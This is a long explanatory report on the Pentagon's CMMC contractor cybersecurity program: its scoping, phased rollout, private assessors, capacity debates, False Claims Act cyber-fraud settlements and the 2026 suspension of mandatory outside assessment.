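An enclave is a separate security domain for sensitive work, which SP 800-171 already allows. The machine shop could put the server, the two programmers' desktops and the milling machine behind their own firewall and block all traffic from the office. The other 18 desktops could then not reach CUI, so they would be out of scope. The shop would need to be ready to explain why they cannot reach it, but would not have to list them or secure them to the CMMC standard.

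The shop could instead keep the drawings on a protected server and let employees view them through a remote desktop. Like the proposed government-wide rule, Part 170 exempts office computers that serve only as a screen, keyboard and mouse. A company with Level 3 work can put a smaller, stricter enclave inside its Level 2 enclave.

A company with an enclave has to meet the same requirements, but on far fewer machines. The enclave can also improve security, since fewer people and programs can reach the drawings. The certificate applies only to the enclave, so a certified company's other systems, such as payroll, may be poorly secured.

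### The four-phase schedule

DoD planned to introduce the requirements over three years, starting on the day the acquisition rule took effect.

**The planned phases**

| Phase | Planned start | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 10, 2025 | Self-assessment at Level 1 or 2 to win a new contract |
| 2 | November 10, 2026 | C3PAO certification for applicable Level 2 contracts; Level 3 at DoD's discretion |
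| 3 | November 10, 2027 | C3PAO certification for all applicable new contracts, and before DoD extends a contract awarded since November 2025; Level 3 for all applicable new contracts |
| 4 | November 10, 2028 | CMMC in all applicable contracts, including extensions of older ones |

The schedule would have given private assessors time to build capacity. The Department of Defense projected 135 C3PAO assessments in the first year and 4,452 in the fourth. The program applies to contracts under which a company handles FCI or CUI on its own systems, but not to very small purchases or contracts solely for off-the-shelf products. Senior acquisition officials can waive CMMC in limited cases, but the company must still meet the underlying security requirements.

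DoD estimated that the acquisition rule would affect more than 337,000 contractors and subcontractors, nearly 230,000 of them small, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. Few could tell exactly when the rule would apply to them. In Part 170, DoD says it "intends" to put the Phase 1 requirements into all applicable solicitations, but the acquisition rule makes CMMC mandatory in contracts only from November 10, 2028. The acquisition rule also does not indicate which contracts would come first, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

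During Phase 1, DoD could require certification by a C3PAO instead of a self-assessment, and could make a self-assessment a condition of extending an older contract. For most companies, though, the main change was that their self-assessment now had a pass mark. The machine shop, which lacked multifactor authentication, could no longer win a Level 2 contract by truthfully reporting its score of 99. But if it wrongly recorded multifactor authentication as complete, it could still give itself conditional status, and no outsider would routinely check. DoD planned to require an outside check for many companies in Phase 2, but suspended that phase four months before it was due to start.

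## 2020 to 2026: the private assessors who certify contractors

DoD assigned the outside assessments to private firms because its own team could not visit about 220,000 contractors and subcontractors every three years, as it wrote in the Federal Register (2024). A private accreditation body authorizes these firms, called C3PAOs, and contractors hire and pay them directly.

### Who does what

The accreditation body is the Cyber AB, founded in 2020 as the CMMC Accreditation Body. Part 170 allows only one such body at a time. GAO reports that DoD signed a memorandum of understanding with the Cyber AB in March 2020 and a "no-cost" contract that November, under which DoD does not pay it. Firms that want to become C3PAOs pay it application and activation fees.

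**The main bodies in the CMMC system**

| Body | Role |
|---|---|
| DoD's CMMC program office | Sets the requirements for assessors and oversees the program |
| Cyber AB | Authorizes C3PAOs, publishes the assessment procedure and code of conduct, decides appeals that a C3PAO could not settle |
| ISACA, a professional certification association | Trains, tests and certifies individual assessors |
| C3PAOs | Carry out Level 2 certification assessments and issue certificates |
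| DIBCAC | Assesses the C3PAOs' own security and carries out Level 3 assessments |

Until recently, a subsidiary of the Cyber AB trained and certified the assessors, so one organization controlled the supply of both the assessment firms and their staff. In December 2025, the Cyber AB announced that it was transferring this work to ISACA and planned to finish by April 2026.

An individual must first qualify as a "certified professional," who can advise contractors and help with assessments under supervision. The next step is to qualify as a certified assessor. Lead assessors need at least five years of experience in cybersecurity, five in management, and three in assessment or auditing.

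A firm must meet 12 requirements to become a C3PAO, according to DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025). The requirements include a background check, a review of foreign ownership and influence, insurance, and a process for appeals. The firm must also pass a DIBCAC assessment against SP 800-171. This precaution is sensible because a C3PAO's files describe the weaknesses of many defense contractors.

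### One assessment from start to finish

Suppose the machine shop has closed its gaps, moved its DoD drawings into an enclave, and now needs a C3PAO's certificate to keep its contract for the bracket. It can find a C3PAO in the Cyber AB's online marketplace. Under the official procedure, as described in Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Updates Coming to the CMMC Level 2 Procedural Guide in December* (2025), the C3PAO confirms which entity it will assess, frames the assessment, deals with any conflicts of interest, and signs a contract with the shop. A-LIGN's *Breaking Down the CMMC Assessment Process* describes the four phases that follow, which cover the steps before, during and after the assessment.

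The team first reviews the shop's security plan and network diagram to check that the proposed scope makes sense. If drawings also reach the shop through an ordinary office mailbox, the mail system belongs in the scope too, and the shop may not be ready for the assessment.

Next, the assessors examine documents, interview staff and test controls. To check that former employees cannot log in, they might read the shop's procedure for closing accounts, then ask the office manager what happens when someone leaves. The interview can reveal that staff don't follow the written procedure. The assessors can also watch the administrator try to log in with an old account.

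Assessors have little time for each check. In its cost estimates, the Department of Defense (2024) assumed that a three-person team would spend 120 hours in total on a small company, including planning and reporting. The team must judge 320 statements, which leaves an average of 22.5 minutes for each. For a larger company, DoD assumed five people and 200 hours, or 37.5 minutes per statement. In that time, an assessor can inspect a setting and question an employee, but cannot test the company's defenses as a patient attacker would.

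If the assessors find a requirement unmet, Part 170 (eCFR) allows them to reconsider it for up to ten business days after the active assessment, provided the shop has more evidence and the C3PAO has not yet delivered its report. A quality control lead at the C3PAO is responsible for observing the assessors' conduct and checking that their work is accurate and complete.

The C3PAO then sends its findings to the shop and uploads them to a DoD database, which passes the result to SPRS. If the shop qualifies for final or conditional status, the C3PAO issues the matching certificate.

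A company that disagrees with the result appeals first to the C3PAO and, if that fails, can appeal to the Cyber AB. Part 170 creates no right that the company could enforce against the government in court, so a company that loses a contract over a mistaken finding depends heavily on this private process.

### The client chooses and pays the assessor

Contractors pay the C3PAOs that assess them, and DoD estimates the fee at about $31,000 for a small company. Contractors can compare C3PAOs before hiring one, and would prefer one with a reputation for passing its clients. A C3PAO may therefore lose business if it is strict, and leniency hurts it only if someone discovers its mistakes. The Cyber AB has a similar conflict of interest because it collects fees from the firms it is supposed to discipline.

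The conflict-of-interest rules deal mainly with consulting. Part 170 bars people from taking part in a certification assessment if they helped prepare the company for any CMMC assessment in the previous three years. Without this rule, an assessor could grade a security plan they had written. But a C3PAO can still sell advice to companies it will not certify, and many companies want a practice assessment before the real one. According to Elevate Consult's *Cyber AB Town Hall 2026* (2026), the Cyber AB had to clarify at its May 2026 public meeting what these practice assessments can and cannot produce.

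These rules do not remove the incentive, because a C3PAO that has never advised a client still wants to be hired again in three years. The stronger safeguard is DIBCAC's power to reassess a certified company and override the C3PAO's result. Its deterrent effect depends on how often DIBCAC uses it, and DIBCAC is a small team that also has to do Level 3 assessments. DoD could weaken the incentive by assigning assessors to companies or paying them itself, but it designed a system in which companies choose and pay their own assessors.

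### Evidence on the assessors' quality

The accreditation system was slow to start. GAO found that none of the 15 pilot acquisitions DoD had allowed for in fiscal 2021 went ahead, partly because of delays in certifying assessors. Companies also worried that different assessors would reach different results.

DoD OIG later checked how the Cyber AB and DoD had vetted C3PAOs. The auditors reviewed the files of 11 of the 48 C3PAOs authorized as of September 21, 2023, according to ExecutiveGov. DoD and the Cyber AB had ensured that all 11 met ten of the 12 requirements, including the security assessment. The failures concerned the other two:

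- The Cyber AB had authorized two C3PAOs without keeping a signed agreement and code of professional conduct for them.
- It had authorized four without verifying that their quality control leads were certified.
- For all 11, it had not adequately verified that a certified assessor and a certified quality control lead were on staff or under contract.

The missing checks matter because the quality control lead is one of the few people in a C3PAO whose job is to question the assessment team's work. DoD had no quality assurance process of its own to catch the errors. It planned to rely on the Cyber AB to meet an international standard for accreditation bodies. In April 2026, DoD OIG still listed eight recommendations from the audit as open.

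The audit can't be used to judge whether C3PAOs' certificates are accurate, because it covered credentials and DoD OIG published it in January 2025, less than a month after the CMMC program took effect. A C3PAO could also be missing a signature and still assess companies competently. To measure quality, DIBCAC would have to reassess a random sample of certified companies and publish how often it disagreed with the C3PAO.

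The certificate totals are weak evidence about how strict C3PAOs are. Elevate Consult's *CMMC Town Hall Reveals Critical Level 2 Updates for Defense Contractors* (2026) gives the February 2026 totals as 896 final certificates and 36 conditional ones, so 96 percent were final. In DIBCAC's earlier assessments, only 25 percent of companies met all 110 requirements. The difference could mean that C3PAOs are lenient, but it could also arise because companies that fail outright get no certificate and so aren't counted, while those that fix their gaps move from conditional to final. Early volunteers also choose when to be assessed and have probably prepared thoroughly.

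### GAO's warning about capacity and waivers

In its March 2026 report, GAO counted 92 authorized C3PAOs and 633 certified assessors, 290 of them qualified to lead a team, as of December 2025. Another 14 firms had passed their DIBCAC assessment and were waiting for authorization, and 14 more were waiting for DIBCAC to assess them.

GAO judged DoD's plans for CMMC against seven elements of a good strategy and found that the plans covered six. They were weak on the seventh, which was planning for outside factors that could cause the program to fail, above all a shortage of assessors. DoD officials had not analyzed these factors because they considered them beyond the department's control. They said the department could rely on waivers if problems arose.

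GAO objected that waivers would not relieve a shortage of assessors, and that frequent use could undermine "the long-term viability of the CMMC program." Waivers granted because assessors are scarce may also exempt contractors that handle more sensitive information. DoD policy calls waivers inappropriate for work that only contractors cleared for classified information can do. Those contractors' suppliers would still need certificates, however long the wait.

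DoD's own acquisition staff, who write the contracts and help decide which companies need a C3PAO, were not ready either. The program office wanted about 113,000 of them, 70 percent of the relevant workforce, to take an introductory course within a year of CMMC's start. By September 2025, 267 had finished it.

DoD accepted GAO's recommendation. In a letter quoted by DefenseScoop, Kirsten Davies, DoD's chief information officer, promised to assess the factors affecting the program, including assessor capacity and demand.

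### What the figure of 76,598 counts

Vendors often compare the number of certificates with a total of 76,598 companies. In the 2024 rule, the Department of Defense estimated that this many companies, 56,689 of them small, would eventually need a Level 2 certificate from a C3PAO. The figure is a forecast for a seven-year rollout, not a count of actual companies.

Infonaligy's *Only 1,042 of 76,598 Companies Have CMMC Level 2 Certification* (2026) wrongly describes 76,598 as the number of organizations that handle CUI. DoD listed another 4,000 companies with CUI that could assess themselves, and it had once hoped to put many more in that group. According to MeriTalk's *DoD Expects More Companies to Need CMMC Level 2 Assessments*, a DoD official said at an early town hall on CMMC 2.0 that splitting Level 2 in this way had proved unworkable and that about 80,000 companies would need outside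 assessment, double the previous estimate.

CyberSheath, which sells CMMC services, uses a figure of 118,000 companies. This is probably an update, because DoD's 2025 acquisition rule raised the estimated number of affected companies to about 337,000. Applying the same 35 percent share as in 2024 gives about 118,000.

DoD's lower figures of 135, 4,452 and 8,350 cover only medium and large companies, in the first, fourth and seventh years of the rollout.

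**DoD's 2024 projection of Level 2 certification assessments, including renewals**

| Year of rollout | Medium and large companies | Small companies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 135 | 382 | 517 |
| 2 | 673 | 1,926 | 2,599 |
| 3 | 2,252 | 6,414 | 8,666 |
| 4 | 4,452 | 12,675 | 17,127 |
| 5 | 4,990 | 14,215 | 19,205 |
| 6 | 6,569 | 18,703 | 25,272 |
| 7 | 8,350 | 23,771 | 32,121 |

C3PAOs had issued over 800 Level 2 certificates by January 2026, according to Summit 7's *Monthly Cyber AB Town Hall Recap January*. By April there were 103 C3PAOs and about 1,100 certificates, according to PJR's *CMMC April 2026 Town Hall Update* (2026). The April certificate count is about 1.4 percent of the 76,598 companies, but the comparison is loose because a certificate applies to a system and one company can hold several.

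It is also about twice what DoD projected for the first year. C3PAOs had been able to issue certificates since the program took effect in December 2024, but Phase 1 had been running for only five months. Certification was slow compared with the eventual need but roughly in line with DoD's plan.

### Too few assessors or too few ready companies

*Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reports that experts think DoD needs thousands of assessors, instead of about 100, to shorten waits and lower fees. The 100 figure matches the number of C3PAOs, which together employ several hundred assessors. Infonaligy also argues that a company's main difficulty is booking an assessor, but it sells help with preparation, so it benefits if contractors fear a long wait.

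Others blame the contractors. ISI Defense's *CMMC Bottleneck Coming* (2026) reports that C3PAOs issued 125 certificates in February 2026, 8 percent of their capacity of 1,496, and attributes the shortfall to a general lack of readiness among contractors. ISI Defense sells CMMC advice, so it has an interest in this diagnosis. Secureframe's *CMMC Ecosystem by the Numbers*, from another vendor, also concludes that readiness is the real bottleneck.

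The two rates give very different timetables for the companies in DoD's estimate:

- At full capacity: 76,598 ÷ 1,496 ≈ 51 months
- At February's actual rate: 76,598 ÷ 125 ≈ 613 months, or about 51 years

ISI Defense does not explain how it calculated capacity, and 1,496 looks too high. Each of the 290 lead assessors counted in December would have had to complete more than five assessments that month, but DoD's estimate for a small company implies that one assessment takes each team member a full working week. Even if the true capacity was half as large, C3PAOs used only about 17 percent of it. In February, 110 assessments were in progress, roughly one per C3PAO, which also suggests spare capacity. A shortage of assessors can't explain why so few companies had certificates at that point.

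But low demand does not prove that companies were unready. Most did not yet need a certificate, because Phase 2 was not due to start until November 2026. Even a company that met all 110 requirements could sensibly put off the expense. Government audits and DIBCAC's 25 percent pass rate are better evidence of unreadiness, though they cover only a small part of the industry.

Assessors could still have become the bottleneck later. Even ISI Defense's generous figure amounts to 17,952 assessments a year, which would cover DoD's projection for the fourth year but not the fifth. By the seventh year, C3PAOs would need almost 80 percent more capacity, largely because certificates expire after three years and companies certified earlier would need to renew. Demand might also have jumped much sooner if DoD had kept the Phase 2 deadline and contractors had rushed to meet it.

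## 2021 to 2026: fraud cases over cybersecurity claims

Few contractors had certificates from outside assessors in 2026, so DoD still relied mostly on what companies reported about their own security. The main legal penalty for lying to DoD about security comes from the False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 because contractors were cheating the government during the Civil War. Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco launched the Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative in October 2021, according to JD Supra's *The DOJ’s Cyber FCA Playbook Is Working as Enforcement Triples and Shows*. The initiative applies the existing Act to companies that knowingly sell deficient security products, misrepresent their security, or fail to monitor and report incidents.

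### The four elements

Under the False Claims Act, a company is liable if it knowingly presents a false claim for payment, or knowingly uses a false record or statement that is material to one. The Justice Department's *United States’ Complaint-in-Intervention* (2024), filed against Georgia Tech, sets out the Act's definitions. The government has to prove four elements: a claim for payment, falsity, knowledge and materiality.

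Suppose the machine shop falsely records multifactor authentication as complete, reports a score of 104 instead of 99, and wins the bracket order with conditional CMMC status.

A claim is a request for money made to the government or to a contractor spending government money on the government's behalf. The false score is not itself a claim, but each invoice the shop sends to the landing gear contractor is one, even though the shop never bills DoD.

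The government can easily show falsity here because the shop reported a specific number and a company official affirmed in SPRS that the requirements were in place. Without such a statement, the government needs the theory of implied false certification, which the Supreme Court accepted in *Universal Health Servs. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016). In that case, a Massachusetts clinic had billed Medicaid for therapy by mostly unlicensed staff. The Court held that a bill can be fraudulent if it makes specific representations about the goods or services but omits violations that make those representations misleading. The theory fits cybersecurity less well, because an invoice for 40 brackets implies much less about the shop's network than a billing code for family therapy implies about the therapist's qualifications.

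Knowledge includes actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and the government does not have to prove an intent to defraud. The shop's owner has actual knowledge if he typed in the false score himself. An executive who refuses to open a consultant's report may be deliberately ignorant. One who signs the annual affirmation without asking anyone whether it is true is probably reckless, but someone who makes an honest mistake after a reasonable check has not committed fraud.

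Materiality is the hardest element in many cybersecurity cases. A false statement is material if it has a natural tendency to influence payment, or could influence it. In Escobar the Court called this standard "demanding." The government's decision to label a requirement a condition of payment is relevant but not decisive, and the fact that it could have refused to pay is not enough to establish materiality. Minor violations are not material. If the government pays a claim in full while knowing of the violation, that is very strong evidence that the requirement is not material. According to Akin Gump's *Summary and Significance of the Supreme Court's Decision in Escobar*, the Court also gave weight to whether the government regularly pays that type of claim despite known violations.

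CMMC makes materiality easier to prove. Without multifactor authentication, the shop could not have had any Level 2 status, so it could not have won the order. Under the earlier rules, DoD had no minimum score, so the shop could argue that DoD would have bought the brackets as readily with a score of 99 as with 104. It could also argue that DoD kept paying contractors even though DoD's auditors had been reporting widespread gaps since 2019. But DoD could know that many contractors fell short without knowing that this shop did.

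### Damages and whistleblowers

A liable company owes triple damages plus a penalty for each false claim, which the complaint against Georgia Tech puts at $13,946 to $27,894 if imposed after February 12, 2024. The government's loss is difficult to calculate, because DoD received brackets that work. Suppose the shop sent 20 invoices and a court valued the missing security at $100,000:

- Damages: 3 × $100,000 = $300,000
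- Penalties: 20 × $13,946 to 20 × $27,894 = $278,920 to $557,880
- Total: $578,920 to $857,880

If the court decided instead that DoD had lost the full price of a $1 million order, damages alone would be $3 million. Companies usually settle for less. The law firm Shumaker's review of recent cases, *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement Reinforces Cybersecurity as a False Claims Act*, describes double damages as typical.

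A whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf in a qui tam suit. The government may take over the case, and a successful whistleblower typically receives 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 qui tam suits over all kinds of fraud in fiscal 2025, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*.

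Defendants have challenged this arrangement as unconstitutional. On September 1, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that it does not violate the Constitution's rules on appointing federal officers. Crowell & Moring's *Next Stop, Supreme Court?* (2026) notes that the court sent two other constitutional arguments back to the trial court. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* reports that similar challenges are pending in the Third and Fifth Circuits. If one succeeds, cybersecurity enforcement will lose its main source of cases.

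### The main settlements

**Selected cybersecurity settlements under the False Claims Act**

| Company or university | Settlement announced | Who brought the problem to light | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | July 2022 | Former head of cybersecurity | $9 million |
| Penn State | October 2024 | Chief information officer of a university laboratory | $1.25 million |
| MORSECORP | March 2025 | Head of security | $4.6 million |
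| Raytheon and Nightwing | May 2025 | Former director of engineering | $8.4 million |
| Illumina | July 2025 | Whistleblower | $9.8 million |
| Aero Turbine | July 2025 | The company itself | $1.75 million |
| Georgia Tech | September 2025 | Two members of its cybersecurity team | $875,000 |
| LOGZONE | June 2026 | DIBCAC | $507,144 |
| Honeywell Aerospace | September 2026 | Former employee | $2,042,518 |
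| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace | November 2026 | Whistleblower | $13 million |

A company that admits to some cybersecurity gaps can still face a fraud case over the ones it leaves out. Aerojet Rocketdyne, which makes rocket engines, argued that it had told the government it did not fully comply with cybersecurity requirements. In 2019 a federal court in California let a fraud case against it continue, because the whistleblower alleged that the company had not disclosed how far short it fell. Aerojet settled on the second day of trial in 2022, and the whistleblower received $2.61 million.

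#### Scores that were wrong by hundreds of points

MORSECORP, a contractor for the Army and Air Force, reported an SPRS score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its score was actually -142. According to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million to Settle Cybersecurity*, MORSECORP admitted in the settlement that it did not update the score until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. It then reported a score of 57, according to JD Supra. The company also admitted that it had used an outside email host for more than four years without ensuring that the host met the government's security baseline for cloud services. The whistleblower received $851,000.

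The consultant's report made it much easier to prove that MORSECORP knew its reported score of 104 was wrong. For invoices before July 2022, the government would have had to show that the company knew about the error or was reckless about it. After that date, MORSECORP kept billing even though it had the correct score in writing.

LOGZONE, which provides logistics services to the Navy, gave itself a perfect score of 110 in October 2021. In February 2024, DIBCAC scored it at -170. The Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act* dates the alleged failures from May 2021 to March 2025, so some apparently continued for a year after the assessment. LOGZONE settled without a finding of liability.

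#### Georgia Tech and the dispute over CUI

Georgia Tech's Astrolavos Lab did cyber-defense research for the Air Force and DARPA, DoD's research agency. According to the Justice Department's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000 to Resolve Civil Cyber-Fraud*, the government alleged that the lab ran no antivirus software until December 2021 and had no system security plan until at least February 2020. In December 2020, the university and its contracting arm reported a campus-wide cybersecurity score of 98. The government alleged that no campus-wide system existed, so the score did not apply to any network that held DoD's information.

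The government's complaint relied heavily on accounts from former employees. One had warned that submitting the campus-wide score would be misleading. Others said that managers gave in to researchers who found the rules burdensome, because these "star quarterbacks" brought in so much contract money. No court tested these accounts.

Georgia Tech asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Crowell & Moring's *From Yellow Jackets to Red Flags* (2025), the university argued that the research did not involve CUI, so DFARS 7012 did not apply, and that its invoices made no specific representations about security. It also argued that security was not material to DoD, which had never asked it to verify the score and had kept paying after learning of the alleged violations.

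The parties went to mediation and settled before the judge ruled on any of this. Crowell & Moring, which advises contractors, infers that the government's complaint was at some risk of dismissal. That is plausible, but the contracts were also fairly small, at about $31 million. Half of the $875,000 was restitution, according to the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement*. If that half reflects the government's estimate of its loss, the government valued the missing security at about 1.4 percent of the contracts' value.

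In a similar case, the government alleged that Penn State had failed to implement parts of SP 800-171 between January 2018 and November 2023. Neither university admitted liability, and the Justice Department did not require either of them to improve its security as part of its settlement, according to Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech ‘Worked Hard to Educate’ DOJ* (2025). Their contracts still required them to protect CUI.

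#### Large contractors and new owners

Raytheon allegedly used an internal development system for unclassified DoD work without the required controls or a security plan. SecurityWeek's *Raytheon, Nightwing to Pay $8.4 Million in Settlement Over Cybersecurity Failures* reports that 29 contracts and subcontracts were affected. The alleged failures ended in 2021, and Raytheon's parent company sold the business in March 2024. The business became part of Nightwing, which joined the settlement even though the Justice Department noted that the conduct predated the purchase. A company buying a contractor therefore has a financial reason to inspect the contractor's security first.

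Aero Turbine settled together with Gallant Capital Partners, the private equity firm that had controlled it. Both disclosed the violations themselves, cooperated and fixed the problems. According to Shumaker, they reportedly paid about 1.5 times the government's loss, instead of the usual two. A discount like this gives a company less reason to come forward if it doesn't expect to be caught.

The Honeywell case concerned one network in one business unit between April 2020 and December 2023. The former employee who sued will receive about $375,800. The government did not allege that anyone had broken into the network.

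In November 2026, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million over contracts with the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA (Smoak, 2026, *ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace to Pay Record $13M to Settle Whistleblower-Originated*). The whistleblower's lawyers call it a record for a cybersecurity case under the Act. ILC's parent company said it had resolved the issues before settling and did not admit liability (Starks, 2026, *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government over allegedly failing to meet*).

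Swiss Automation, a precision machining company, is the closest real counterpart to the machine shop. In December 2025 it settled for about $420,000 over allegations that it had failed to protect technical drawings, according to Lollar, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter.

#### A case about a product

Illumina makes gene-sequencing machines. The government alleged that it had sold federal agencies machines whose software had security flaws, while claiming that the software met cybersecurity standards. The alleged falsehood was about the product, so the case did not depend on CUI, DFARS 7012 or an SPRS score. The Act can therefore apply to a company that holds no sensitive government information, if the company misrepresents the security of what it sells the government.

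### Yearly totals

The Justice Department recovered more than $52 million in nine cybersecurity settlements in fiscal 2025, which ended that September. According to Covington (2026), that was three times the previous year's amount, which implies roughly $17 million in fiscal 2024. JD Supra says the tripling took two years. It also counts at least 15 settlements since the initiative began, so nine in one year was a sharp increase.

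Cybersecurity still made up less than 1 percent of the $6.8 billion that the department obtained under the Act that year. Health care accounted for more than $5.7 billion. The totals also depend on a few large cases. Swiss Automation, LOGZONE and Honeywell, which all settled in fiscal 2026, paid a total of about $3 million. A month after the fiscal year ended, ILC agreed to pay more than four times that amount.

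### Do these cases deter anyone?

The amounts the government recovered don't show whether other contractors improved their security, so any judgment about deterrence has to start from the incentives.

The chance of paying a settlement is small. DoD's 2024 estimates imply that about 80,600 companies would need CMMC Level 2. Even if all nine settlements in fiscal 2025 had involved such companies (Illumina's did not), only about one company in 9,000 would have settled that year. The $52 million in settlements comes to about $645 for each of the 80,600 companies. If only one in ten had overstated its security, the average for those companies would still be only about $6,450. DoD estimates that an outside assessment costs a small company a little over $10,000 a year, and fixing the network can cost far more.

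By this rough calculation, a company that cared only about money might choose to lie. But the calculation leaves out the risk of losing future contracts, as well as legal fees, which Report on Research Compliance says often exceed the settlement. It also leaves out cases that are still secret. The lawyer for the whistleblowers at both universities said in 2025 that her firm alone had more than a dozen cybersecurity cases under seal and was investigating another dozen.

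Settlements are also small compared with the business at stake. Georgia Tech paid about 2.8 percent of the value of the disputed contracts. According to the complaint, its contracting arm signed more than $423 million in government contracts in 2022, so the settlement was about 0.2 percent of that year's total. Raytheon's $8.4 million settlement comes to about $290,000 per affected contract. LOGZONE paid less, but the payment may have hurt more because the company is much smaller.

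Insiders brought eight of the ten cases in the table. Several had been responsible for security or information technology, so they knew both what the company had reported and what was on its network. A whistleblower's share of the recovery can be hundreds of thousands of dollars, or even millions, which gives insiders a strong reason to come forward. But a machine shop with a dozen employees may have no security manager, and the owner who submitted the score may be the only person who knows it is false. Whistleblowing therefore works better against large organizations than against the small suppliers that make up most of the industry.

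Enforcement is also slow. The alleged failures at Raytheon began in 2015, ten years before the settlement. The Honeywell whistleblower sued in 2022 and waited until 2026. A foreign intelligence service could have copied everything on a poorly protected network long before the company paid anything.

The government can bring these cases without a breach. For example, JD Supra reports no indication that anyone compromised MORSECORP's protected information. Shumaker quotes Brenna Jenny, a senior Justice Department official, as saying that the cases are about misrepresentation and are not meant to punish the victims of breaches. This distinction is sensible because if liability followed from the breach itself, companies would have a reason to avoid detecting or reporting breaches, and a careless company that nobody had attacked would owe nothing. But without a breach the government has trouble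 proving its loss, which Crowell & Moring suggests may have lowered Georgia Tech's payment.

### The contractors' reply

Contractors object that the government is punishing disagreements over vague rules as fraud. Georgia Tech said the government had mischaracterized the university's commitment to cybersecurity, and its lawyers argued that the government had not adequately explained how the rules applied to the university, according to *Ga. Tech Says Gov't Hasn't Shown Cybersecurity False Claims* (Wilson, 2025). A contractor may receive unmarked CUI, and DoD's own offices have disagreed about what SP 800-171 requires. According to National Law Review, the Supreme Court warned in *Escobar* against using the False Claims Act to punish "garden-variety breaches of contract."

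The objection has some merit when the dispute is about whether the rules apply at all. No court decided whether the Astrolavos Lab held CUI, so nobody outside the case can tell. The government also sued Georgia Tech for negligent misrepresentation, which requires only carelessness. A university that made an honest mistake about its research contracts could face years of litigation and settle because that would cost less than winning in court.

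Vague requirements can't explain the largest errors, because an honest disagreement about one requirement changes a score by only a few points. LOGZONE's two scores were 280 points apart. MORSECORP's were 246 points apart, and the company kept the higher score on file for almost a year after its own consultant corrected it. The government's case is strongest when a company reported a specific score and someone competent told it the score was wrong.

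### Outside assessment and fraud liability

An outside assessment and the threat of a fraud case can partly substitute for each other, since both give a company a reason not to inflate its score. Ramish and Prince (2026) argue in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* that after DoD suspended mandatory outside assessment in July 2026, more depended on the accuracy of companies' own statements, which is where fraud liability arises. An outside assessment can also make a fraud case harder to win. A company with a certificate from a C3PAO can argue that it reasonably believed it complied, which makes knowledge harder to prove, so a lenient assessor could protect a careless client.

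But fraud liability is a poor replacement for assessment when a contractor makes an honest mistake. A contractor that misunderstands a requirement and reports its score in good faith owes nothing under the Act, and its network stays insecure. An assessor can find the gap without proving what anyone knew.

Fraud cases also depend on someone measuring a company's security. DIBCAC's assessment exposed LOGZONE, and a private consultant's score was central to the case against MORSECORP. Georgia Tech could argue that DoD never tried to verify its score and so could not have cared much about it. Regular assessments would weaken that defense and cover small companies where a whistleblower is unlikely.

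Liability makes assessments more reliable. A company could hide a server from an assessor, produce a false log or switch off a control after the assessment. It is less likely to do so if a former employee can sue over it and an executive has to affirm every year that the controls are still in place.

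## July to December 2026: the suspension of mandatory outside assessment

DoD suspended Phase 2 of CMMC on July 13, 2026, in two memoranda. In one, Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, ordered the suspension and a 60-day review of the whole program. In the other, Michael Duffey, the under secretary in charge of acquisition, told contracting staff how to carry out the suspension. Contractors had complained about the cost for years, but the decision still surprised many of them, according to Washington Technology's *CMMC suspension caught industry off guard, but the reasons did not* (2026).

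### What stopped and what stayed in force

During the suspension, program managers may require only a self-assessment, at Level 1 or Level 2. DoD CIO's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures*, attached to Duffey's memorandum as instructions, bars them from requiring a certificate from a C3PAO or Level 3, the stricter tier for DoD's most critical programs. The later phases, due in 2027 and 2028, are also on hold, according to Washington Technology's *DOD suspends CMMC Phase 2, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* (2026).

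Some program offices had already written the higher requirements into solicitations and contracts. Contracting officers had to amend open solicitations "as soon as practicable" but had longer to change existing contracts. A contractor has to keep meeting the old requirement until its own contract changes, and the timing may vary between contracting offices, as Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, warned clients.

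The instructions also ban all CMMC waivers during the review. Senior acquisition officials therefore cannot excuse a company even from a self-assessment.

The other requirements remain in force. DoD CIO's *About CMMC*, the program's official web page, confirms that contractors must still complete Phase 1 self-assessments and protect information under DFARS 7012. DoD says it will enforce Revision 2 of SP 800-171 through self-assessments and "select government-led assessments." According to Ramish and Prince, the strict limits on unfinished work also remain. The machine shop therefore still needs multifactor authentication to get any Level 2 status, but nobody outside the shop has to confirm it.

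Ramish and Prince also noticed that DoD gave no instructions for subcontracts. Suppose the landing gear contractor had required the shop to get a C3PAO's certificate. When DoD removes that requirement from the main contract, the shop's subcontract doesn't change automatically. The contractor might prefer to keep the requirement, since it would also be in trouble if a supplier leaked its drawings.

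### Whether a memorandum can suspend a rule

DoD adopted CMMC through two regulations after public comment, and it amended neither in July. *CMMC Updates*, from NCMBC, a North Carolina center that helps companies win defense work, concludes that both remain in force as written. On this reading, DoD has only stopped using its discretion to require the higher assessments.

McLaughlin and Rishikof (2026), in *Rulemaking by Memo*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, argue that DoD changed the substance of the rule when it ordered officials to strip requirements from existing contracts. They concede that an agency can usually slow down a phased schedule, but say that a substantive change normally requires another round of public comment. They also argue that DoD failed to justify its reversal. Under a 2025 Supreme Court decision, an agency that changes policy must acknowledge the change, explain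 it, and consider those who relied on the old policy. Here that would include the assessment firms and the contractors that had spent money to be ready by November.

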